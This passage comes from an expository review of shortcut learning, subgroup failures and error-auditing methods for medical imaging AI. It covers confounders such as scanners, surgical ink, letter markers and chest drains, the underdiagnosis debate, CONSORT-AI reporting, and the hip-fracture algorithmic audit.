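| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last comparison, the network was no better than guessing. An audit that balanced only age and sex would have missed the problem.

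Matching might also make the task harder, for example by comparing fractures with other painful injuries. To check this, Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to a hip-fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. The comparison is inexact because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, but it shows that a model can detect hip fractures without these shortcuts.

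The design of the Mount Sinai network probably encouraged the shortcut. The researchers shrank each whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the result to ten numbers. A thin fracture line may have been lost in this process. The scanner model explained eight of the ten numbers better than any other variable. Gale's model, by contrast, first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai result is therefore good evidence that a network can reach 0.78 without detecting fractures, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens in networks designed for clinical use.

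A shortcut based on patient data can also mislead the radiologist who uses the score. If the network has already used the patient's age, a radiologist who then adjusts for age counts the same evidence twice. The team simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. This method had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap.

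### Surgical ink and letter markers

If reviewers suspect that an object in an image is affecting a model's score, they can add or remove the object and see whether the score changes. Julia Winkler and colleagues did this with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. They ran all three sets through a network approved as a medical device in Europe.

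| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same in all three sets, so the disease cannot explain the 41 extra false positives. The researchers suspected that ink had been more common around melanomas in the training images, which would have let the network use it as a shortcut. The crop produced fewer false positives than the photographs without ink, which suggests that the network was also responding to other things in the background, or that a closer view of the mole helped. In a later experiment, Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars to skin images. Four of the scale bar designs cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%.

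The letters on an X-ray, which show left or right and sometimes identify the technician, can have a similar effect. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes an experiment by Paul Yi's group at the University of Maryland on the MURA collection of arm X-rays. The group trained one network on the original images, one on images with the letters blacked out and one on the letters alone. A radiologist then reviewed 500 heatmaps for each network.

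The first network's heatmaps emphasized the markers in 89% of cases. With the markers covered, 91% of the heatmaps emphasized bones and other anatomy. The network given only the markers reached an AUC of 0.638, so the markers contained some information about which X-rays were abnormal. For example, one marker might have belonged to a technician who worked mostly in the emergency department.

But covering the markers barely changed the overall AUC, which rose from 0.844 to 0.857. If the network had depended heavily on a useful shortcut, its AUC on images from the same source should have dropped without it. The markers probably distracted the network more than they replaced the anatomy. A heatmap can show where a network is sensitive, but measuring the size of the effect takes an experiment like this one. Yi's group recommended recording such possible confounders when assembling a data set,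 according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021).

### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In 2020, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any feature that identified the source also identified the diagnosis. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers took their negative images from a collection of children aged 1 to 5. A network could score well on such data by distinguishing children from adults.

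DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detectors to find out what they had learned. Their first data set combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with the NIH collection. The second, which they expected to be safer, used positive and negative images from one region of Spain. Networks trained on either set had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources. On the other set, their AUC dropped to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, so they lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

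A model's performance can drop at a new hospital even if the model is reading the disease. The images from scientific papers probably showed unusually clear disease, while the Spanish images were labelled by laboratory test, so some of the positive ones showed lungs that looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap in performance remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks, so the size of the network was probably not the cause.

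Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also letter markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The detectors usually gave the altered images the opposite classification from the originals, so the alterations included most of the features the detectors relied on.

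DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letter markers between a positive and a negative image to measure the markers' effect. In their example, the negative image's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive set, also raised the estimated probability.

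Testing at a new hospital might still miss some shortcuts. Networks learned to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and could still do so at unfamiliar hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both the old and the new hospital, a detector can use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy. The team concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

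These detectors probably had little direct effect on patients. According to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed one of the models. The researchers also warned that a detector can seem to work properly on a few X-rays when its problems are clear only across many. Their main advice, reported in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, was that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

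### Telling a biased cohort from a hard task

A model can score low because a shortcut has stopped working or because the disease is hard to see. The tests these teams used should give different results in each case.

| Test | If the model relies on a shortcut | If the task is simply hard |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the site or scanner from the image | Succeeds | May succeed or fail |
| Match patients, or balance disease rates between sites | AUC drops | AUC stays about the same |
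| Cover, remove or swap the suspected feature | Scores change substantially | Scores change little |
| Test at a new site | AUC usually drops | AUC is about as low as before, if patients and labels are similar |

Predicting the site from an image is the easiest test but the weakest evidence, because it shows only that a clue is available. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes networks trained to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did surprisingly well. They could use differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and some of their success may have come from signs of age and sex in the X-rays, which are linked to what people eat and drink. When the researchers blocked one clue, the networks learned another, so removing a known confounder does not make a model safe.

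Reviewers can also test for one image property at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 paper, used networks that each responded to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The curated collections could still have contained other shortcuts.

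Matching requires records of the suspected confounders, which public collections often lack. Masking a marker with a black box still reveals where the marker was. If technicians at one hospital always place markers in the same corner, the box can identify the hospital. Cropping every image to the same anatomy avoids this but leaves clues within the anatomy, such as contrast.

Work on newer models has met the same difficulties. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on both X-rays and report text in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They attached 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, to successive stages of the model's image network to predict the disease from the information available at each stage. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread across an image affected a network's confidence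 in early stages, whereas a local object affected it later.

For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence rose sharply at a late stage, which fits the network using chest drains as a shortcut. But it rose in positive images both with and without a drain, and the final AUC was only slightly higher for images with one (0.840 against 0.812). In the Spanish PadChest collection, confidence rose early, which could mean the network had picked up noise from a scanner. But one of the two scanners supplied only 4 of the 82 pneumothorax cases in the test set, and its images also had an "R" in the corner. The researchers could not tell which kind of shortcut was involved.

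Three of the five NIH images that Pedersen and colleagues examined closely had a visible drain but were marked as having none, and one PadChest image labelled with lung disease showed a skull instead of a chest. Wrong drain annotations mix images with and without drains, which can make a shortcut look weaker than it is. The researchers therefore treat their results as signs of shortcuts, not proof.

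### The dispute over underdiagnosis

The same question arises when a model does worse for some groups of patients than for others. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the network reported "no finding" but the label recorded a disease. Underdiagnosis was more common in women, younger patients, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. Patients in more than one of these groups often had even higher rates of underdiagnosis. False alarms tended to be less common in these groups. The researchers concluded that such models could worsen existing inequalities in care.

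Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker objected in 2022 that differences in the data could have produced the same gaps. The training and test images came from random splits of the same collections, so any bias in the labels or the choice of patients was present in both. They argued that nobody could say how much of the gaps came from the model without knowing the extent of that bias.

Wrong labels can make a network appear to miss disease more often in one group than in another, even when it is equally good at finding disease in both. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease label, and the network finds 80% of real disease in both groups. In the first group, all the labels are correct, so the network misses 20 patients and the underdiagnosis rate is 20%. In the second group, 20 of the labels are wrong because a text program misread the reports. The network misses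 16 of the 80 patients who are really ill and correctly finds nothing in, say, 18 of the 20 who are healthy, so the measured rate is 34%.

Label errors can also hide a real gap between patient groups. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, and a network trained on their reports learns to do the same, the measured underdiagnosis rate will be too low for that group.

Unequal disease rates, by contrast, can cause a real gap. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, using 2,002 synthetic brain scans with labels known to be correct. They added a harmless change in brain shape to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. When the change was next to the diseased area, the network's sensitivity was 22 percentage points higher for scans with the change than for scans without it,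 and its false-positive rate was 20 points higher, after subtracting the small differences that existed without the change. The network therefore missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms in the group with less disease, the same combination that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. Its overall accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.7%, so the bias could not be detected from that figure alone.

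Stanley and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by giving more weight during training to the rarer combinations, such as diseased scans without the change, so that disease status and group membership were not linked in the weighted data. This worked because they knew exactly which feature was causing the problem, and developers of real systems seldom know that.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defended their conclusion in a published reply. A real gap harms patients whether it comes from the network's design or from the data. The objection is strongest for wrong labels, which can create a measured gap even when the network is equally accurate for both groups. The label checks on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR make this a serious possibility, but they did not establish whether label errors were more common in some groups than others.

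Better labels would be the most useful evidence for explaining the gap between groups. Researchers could take a random sample of patients from each group, including patients labeled healthy whom the network also classified as healthy, and establish the diagnosis from a same-day CT scan or from several radiologists who do not know the patient's group. If the gap disappeared, wrong labels would be the likely cause. If it remained, researchers could compare patients of similar age with equally severe disease and X-rays from the same scanners. If the gap then disappeared, that would suggest one group's cases were harder to detect. If it still remained, researchers could retrain the network with equal disease rates in each group, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals, to test whether it had been using group membership as a shortcut.

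## 2019 to 2020: error auditing and the chest-drain case

The teams that exposed shortcuts based on hospitals, ink and letter markers mostly tested for a shortcut they already suspected. A model can also do badly on a group of patients that nobody has thought to check. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) called this problem hidden stratification. Luke Oakden-Rayner and Gustavo Carneiro in Adelaide wrote it with Jared Dunnmon and Christopher Ré at Stanford, and the four published a longer version in April 2020. Oakden-Rayner had previously reviewed the labels of ChestX-ray14.

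Most labels are broad. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look different and need different treatment, and a model's average score depends mainly on the common ones. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, imagine a cancer detector with a sensitivity of 95%, the same as a doctor's. If an aggressive type makes up 5% of cancers, the detector could miss every case of it and still reach 95%. The doctor would probably miss fewer of these cases, because doctors train hard to recognise aggressive cancers.

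The team tried three ways of finding weak subgroups: labelling them in advance, auditing the model's errors, and having software sort the cases into clusters. All three need only the test set, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

### Labelling subgroups in advance

In a method the team called schema completion, experts list the subgroups that could matter and label them in the test set. A professional body could agree on one list for a task and apply it to every product. But the method cannot reveal a subgroup that the experts left out, and new treatments can make a list out of date. Lists also grow quickly. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin-disease data set with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out important visual subgroups. They suggest testing only the subgroups that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be difficult for the model. For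 a pneumothorax detector, these would include patients without a chest drain.

Some of this labelling does not require a doctor. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people without medical training studied guides to chest drains and then labelled them in more than 3,500 X-rays. A drain detector trained on their labels had an AUC of about 0.90 on held-out images labelled by a radiologist.

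Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the method on the Australian hip-fracture model whose AUC had stayed at 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched the patients. The model missed about 2% of all fractures (sensitivity 0.981) but 10% of subtle ones (0.900), where a doctor is most likely to need help. It also missed about 9% of cervical fractures (0.911), which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total, so they barely affected the average. The AUCs for these subgroups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so the problem was clear only from the sensitivities at the model's chosen threshold.

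The study also reported the subgroup AUCs for MURA, the collection of arm X-rays, which ranged from 0.98 for metal hardware to 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware was rarer than fractures and had less accurate labels, yet the network detected it best, probably because metal is bright on an X-ray. The team thought poor detection of degenerative joint disease was unlikely to harm patients, since the condition is rarely urgent.

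To test possible causes separately, the team used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained networks on the broad labels alone. Removing three-quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training set reduced accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but on marine mammals as a whole only from 69% to 65%. Giving random labels to a quarter of the mountain photographs reduced accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, and on their broad class from 87% to 82%. Too few examples or poor labels can each make a network less accurate on a subgroup without much effect on its accuracy for the broad class.

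### The chest-drain audit

An error audit takes less work than labelling every conceivable subgroup and can reveal one that nobody expected, but its success depends on what the reviewer can notice.

The team audited a network that John Zech, the lead author of the pneumonia study, had trained on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce a well-known Stanford model. Oakden-Rayner looked through examples of its false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. To check this, Oakden-Rayner labelled the test images for drains and the team measured the network's performance again. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 was close to the Stanford team's published result and did not reveal this gap.

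The longer version also reports that, at a threshold where the network flags half of the negative images, it missed 1% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 15% of those without. Even if only a fifth of the pneumothoraces had no drain, those cases would make up about four-fifths of the misses, which helps explain why a radiologist could spot the pattern by eye.

The untreated cases matter most because an alarm can still change what happens to the patient. Doctors may not have noticed the air, and a large or growing pneumothorax can be fatal. When a patient has a drain, a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax, so the test set mostly measured how well the network detected cases doctors already knew about.

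Some of the treated cases may not have tested whether the network could detect air. In the earlier label review, Oakden-Rayner had found that X-rays with a drain often showed no other sign of pneumothorax, probably because the treatment had worked. The label is still defensible, since the patient is being treated for a pneumothorax, but the network may be detecting only the drain.

### Problems with the published figures

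Both versions of the study state that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. This does not fit the AUCs. If the team compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC should be the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91

The published figure of 0.87 would require drains in about 59% of the cases. The sensitivities were 99% with a drain, 85% without and 94% overall, which implies a similar share, about 64%. Pedersen and colleagues, who used the official ChestX-ray14 test split and a different set of drain labels, list drains in 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax images, or 63%.

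The 80% figure may have come from the label review. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), reprints that review alongside the longer version of the study. Oakden-Rayner examined 50 images labelled as pneumothorax and reported that 80% of the positive cases had drains. The labels matched the images in 90% of cases overall, but in only 60% of cases without a drain. The hidden stratification study gives the same 90% and 60% as positive predictive values for test images with and without a drain. These two figures probably describe the accuracy of the labels rather than of the network's positive predictions.

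A lower share of drains would not change the gap between 0.94 and 0.77, but the 60% could explain part of it. If 40% of the "pneumothoraces" without a drain were really healthy, and the network scored them like any other healthy image, each would outrank a random negative half of the time. The AUC for the real pneumothoraces without a drain would then have to be 0.95 for the whole group's AUC to be 0.77, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. On those assumptions, the network would be just as good at finding untreated cases as treated ones.

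That estimate is extreme, because the wrongly labelled images probably include mimics such as skin folds, which a network would tend to score higher than an ordinary healthy X-ray. The 60% is also based on only about ten images. Still, readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the gap comes from the network and how much from the labels.

### Evidence from other models

Untreated pneumothoraces may also be harder to see. The team acknowledged that radiologists often miss small ones, and that this could have widened the gap. Counting false alarms on X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax would test for a shortcut more directly, but the team did not report this count.

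Other groups have found the same gap. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on two collections. In the mixed test sets, half of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain.

| Test images | AUC, mixed | AUC, with drains | AUC, without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
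| ChestX-ray14 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The mixed AUCs are close to the averages of the other two, as they should be. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original result using drain labels produced by a program. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on both images and text, and five were better at detecting pneumothoraces with drains than those without. The sixth did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another collection, so its performance could hardly drop when drains were absent.

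These studies used pneumothorax labels from reports, so wrong labels could have affected them too. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used a collection in which an outline marks the air in each positive image. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Tubes were slightly more common among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces (77%) than among the largest (71%), so cases without a tube were not generally smaller. They compared the models' performance on small pneumothoraces with and without a tube and concluded that the models used tubes as a shortcut. This is better evidence than the original audit provided, because neither size nor wrong labels can easily explain the difference in performance.

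A detector can recognise pneumothorax without using chest drains as a shortcut. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product from the Australian company Annalise.ai. The product's AUC for simple pneumothorax, which does not push the heart and windpipe to one side, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 on X-rays without a drain.

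Seah and colleagues attribute the result to the product's training on labels for 124 findings, including drains, which may have taught it to distinguish a drain from a pneumothorax. Better test labels could also have helped, since three chest radiologists read every case with access to the patient's other images and any CT report. The result needs confirmation elsewhere because the company paid for the study and employed most of its authors, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain.

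Researchers still use chest drains to study shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) built training sets so that 75% of the images with a pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of the other images did not.

### Clustering the cases

The team's third method used software to look for the subgroups. Before a network produces its score, it reduces each image to a list of numbers, and images that it processes in similar ways have similar lists. The team grouped these lists with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

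The team ran k-means separately on the images in each class, dividing them into two, three, four and then five clusters. In each run, they considered only clusters with more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were farthest apart. A person could compare the two clusters and look for what distinguished them.

| Class and subgroup | Share in the high-error cluster | Share in the low-error cluster |
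|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: chest drain | 17% | 84% |
| MURA abnormal: metal hardware | 29% | 26% |
| MURA abnormal: degenerative joint | 12% | 8% |

For pneumothorax, the method separated most of the images with drains from those without, even though it had no drain labels. It failed on MURA, where degenerative joints made up 43% of the abnormal cases but at most 12% of either selected cluster. Most of them were therefore probably in clusters that the selection rule discarded.

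Even the success with drains came from an easier test than a real search, because the team already knew about the drains and could count them in each cluster. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to notice them by looking at the images, much as in an audit. The researchers called the method a first attempt, and Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon wrote that they had already begun exploring techniques that might work better than k-means.

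### What an audit can miss

A reviewer can easily overlook a rare subgroup. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, and 10 of them have an unusual form that the model always misses. If the model also misses 20% of the other 990, it misses 208 patients in total. A reviewer who checks a random 50 of these will see two or three of the unusual cases, and could reasonably attribute them to chance. The k-means procedure would not help, because 10 images are too few to form their own cluster. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon accept that audits detect only fairly large effects, which show up in the number of images a person can review.

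Reviewers can also miss a pattern because they do not recognise it. Radiologists can easily see a chest drain and recognise its link to pneumothorax. Slight differences in contrast or noise between scanners are much harder to notice, but networks can use them to identify a hospital.

Some patterns that reviewers notice in a model's errors are false leads, because they are just as common among its correct results. The longer version of the study therefore describes an audit as comparing the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. Labelling drains across the test set made that comparison possible.

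Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend combining an audit with a list of known subgroups. Reviewers would check the listed subgroups first, then look for errors not explained by those subgroups. They would add any new subgroup to the list so that developers of other products can test for it.

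## 2020 to 2022: error review becomes a written procedure

The audit that exposed the chest-drain gap followed no written method and depended on what one radiologist noticed, so another hospital would have had to devise its own. In 2020, two guidelines for clinical trials added error analysis to what researchers should report. In 2022, Liu and colleagues published the medical algorithmic audit, a step-by-step procedure for reviewing errors.

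### Error analysis in clinical trials

Medical journals use a checklist called CONSORT for reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive a treatment. A companion checklist called SPIRIT covers protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial begins. An international group extended both checklists to trials of AI systems in September 2020, as described in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020). The group collected 29 candidate items and surveyed 103 people, including doctors, computer scientists, regulators and patients. At a two-day meeting, 31 of them voted on the items, each of which needed 80% support to be included. The final CONSORT-AI list has 14 items.

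Under item 19, researchers should describe the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or justify not doing such an analysis. Under the matching item in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (SPIRIT-AI), researchers should specify in the protocol how they plan to find and analyse errors, or explain why they have no such plans.

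Both items let researchers decide what counts as a performance error, which can be a small drop in accuracy, a wrong prediction or a failure to produce any output. Neither item specifies how to analyze the errors, and researchers can comply by giving a reason for not doing an analysis.

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI and found that 77% complied with item 19. They counted a trial as compliant if they judged the item not applicable, so the share that analysed errors was probably lower. Only ten of the trials said they had used CONSORT-AI, and only three of the 52 journals required or recommended it.

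Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, were stricter. They gave full credit only if a report explained how the researchers found errors, described the cases, discussed the implications and set out ways to reduce the risk, or gave a reason for doing no analysis. Of 74 reports, 27 (36.5%) met this standard. Nearly all of those trials tested language models, so the figure is weak evidence about imaging AI. It is also not evidence of a decline since 2024, because the scoring rules differed. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* also found that protocols and published results often lacked information on error analysis.

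Most studies of imaging AI test software on stored X-rays and scans rather than in trials, so the two trial guidelines do not cover them. When the CONSORT-AI group searched the main US trial register in May 2019, it found 316 trials of AI systems, seven of which had published results.

### Scoping and mapping

Liu and colleagues adapted their procedure from a framework that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had written for organisations that audit their own AI systems. The procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Either the developer or a hospital can carry it out. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can control which patients the model is used for and which images it receives.

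Auditors cannot rely on their knowledge of how radiologists make mistakes, because a model makes different ones. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% to 70% of radiologists' errors are failures of perception. A radiologist may overlook a faint sign, search only part of the image, or stop looking after finding one abnormality. A model processes the whole image, but it may fail on a case that any radiologist would find easy.

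In the scoping stage, the auditors write down the model's intended use and intended impact. The procedure's main example is a hip-fracture model intended to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone on emergency department X-rays, so that doctors could admit the patient and order more scans if necessary. Its intended impact was faster surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better health afterwards. These statements help auditors judge how much each type of error matters. A missed fracture delays surgery, while a false alarm may lead to a needless admission. The auditors also list any outcomes so serious that they should never happen, comparable to operating on the wrong leg.

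The failure modes and effects analysis begins with mapping. In this engineering method, a team asks how each step of a process could fail and what would follow. The auditors map the software, from how images are selected and processed to the output. They also map the clinical task, including who sees the output, what they do with it and who might catch a mistake. The hip-fracture model, for example, was not designed for hips with metal implants, and other software was supposed to filter out those images. One possible failure is that the filter misses an implant and the model scores the image anyway.

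### The risk priority number

A team may list dozens of possible failures, so it gives each one a risk priority number to decide which to investigate first. The number usually combines scores for how severe the consequences would be, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how likely staff are to detect it in time. The hip-fracture team left out the detection score because most of the failures would have been hard for staff to catch and so would have scored about the same.

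The team scored severity from 1 (no injury and no treatment needed) to 4 (possible injury or death, and extreme loss of trust). It scored occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Engineers usually multiply the scores, as in these invented examples.

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses a subtle fracture and the patient goes home | 3 | 3 | 9 |
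| The model flags a deformed but unbroken hip and the patient has a needless scan | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| The model misses an obvious fracture and the patient dies of complications | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The model returns no result and a doctor reads the X-ray as usual | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The last two failures have the same number, although one kills a patient and the other is a nuisance. The scores are ranks rather than measurements. A failure that happens three times a day is about 550 times as frequent as one that happens once in six months, but the scale scores them 4 and 1. An 8 therefore does not mean twice as much expected harm as a 4, and no total can show that a system is safe. Liu and colleagues advise against setting a threshold for acceptable risk. They recommend using the number only to rank the failures and to provide a baseline for later audits.

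The ranking depends on who does the scoring. If a second rater scored the needless scan one step higher on both scales, its number would double from 6 to 12, moving it to the top of the table. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that failure modes and effects analysis has problems with reproducibility and may be incomplete, but they give no figures for how much raters disagree. They recommend defining the scale in advance. Having two people score the list separately would also help, because they could then discuss any failures they ranked differently.

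### Documents to collect

To prepare for testing, the auditors then gather the statements and risk analysis from the earlier stages, the results of previous evaluations, a summary of the model and its version, and a description of each data set and how it was labelled. A data flow diagram shows what happens to an image between the scanner and the model, including which images the system discards.

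Liu and colleagues consider the training images a low priority for error review. A network can make almost no errors on these images and still perform poorly in use, so those errors reveal little. A description of the training data is often more useful, because it can show which patients were rare or absent.

Test data need reliable labels, which hospitals often lack for software already in use. Auditors may have to rely on incident reports and user complaints instead. These include only the errors somebody noticed, so they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

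Auditors rarely get access to a model's code, because companies treat it as a trade secret. For most purposes, they only need to be able to submit new images and see the output.

### Three kinds of test

In exploratory error analysis, a clinician looks through every false positive and false negative for shared features and for surprising individual errors. This kind of review exposed the chest-drain gap.

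Subgroup testing compares the model's performance across groups of cases. Some groups can be formed from recorded information, such as age, sex or hospital. Liu and colleagues reprint results for a system that detects diabetic eye disease. It wrongly flagged about 8% of healthy or mildly affected eyes in one data set from a clinic and about 27% in a survey of Malay adults in Singapore (specificities of 92.2% and 73.3%). Other groups depend on clinical knowledge and usually need new labels, as chest drains did. The team can use the risk priority numbers to decide which labels are worth the time.

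In adversarial testing, auditors deliberately change the input or choose difficult cases to see how badly the model can fail. Swapping the letter markers on COVID-19 X-rays was one such test. Hospitals seldom have to worry about tampering with X-rays, so the main aim is to learn what happens in the worst realistic case.

Auditors can also use heatmaps, but these are easy to misread. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned about confirmation bias in a 2021 article, which is reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's thesis. If a heatmap highlights the lung, a doctor tends to assume that the model used the same sign there that the doctor would have. They cited an experiment in which even untrained networks produced reassuring heatmaps, and recommended looking for patterns across many heatmaps rather than using one to justify a single result.

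### The hip-fracture audit

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to the Australian model that had kept its AUC of 0.99 in the earlier matching test. William Gale had trained it on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of them with fractures. For the comparison with radiologists, the team randomly chose 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without from emergency patients whose images were not in the training set.

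The reference standard was unusually good because the team combined X-ray reports with later CT and MRI scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. In the larger set from which the 400 hips came, surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the model's errors.

The model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 99.5%, while the highest figures for any radiologist were 94.5% and 97.5%. But the scoring rule favoured the model. Radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not a fracture" or "no fracture", and the main analysis counted only the first answer as positive. A radiologist who answered "likely fracture" for a broken hip and asked for another scan was therefore marked as having missed it. When the team also counted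 "likely fracture" as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.958 to 1.000 that includes the model's result.

The team also tested the model on 81 hips from Stanford, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold of 0.62 chosen in Adelaide, the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures, and sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 59% to 87%, but even the top of that range is well below the Adelaide figure. The team concluded that the model would be unusable at Stanford with that threshold.

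The AUC can stay high while sensitivity falls because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a fracture that would have scored 0.8 in Adelaide scores 0.5 at Stanford, and healthy hips score lower too, the order is the same but the fracture is now below the threshold. The team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to restore sensitivity to about 97%, with a specificity of 88%. The team chose that threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so both figures would probably be somewhat worse in new patients. In the manuscript version in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, the team wrote that it had no reasonable explanation for the shift.

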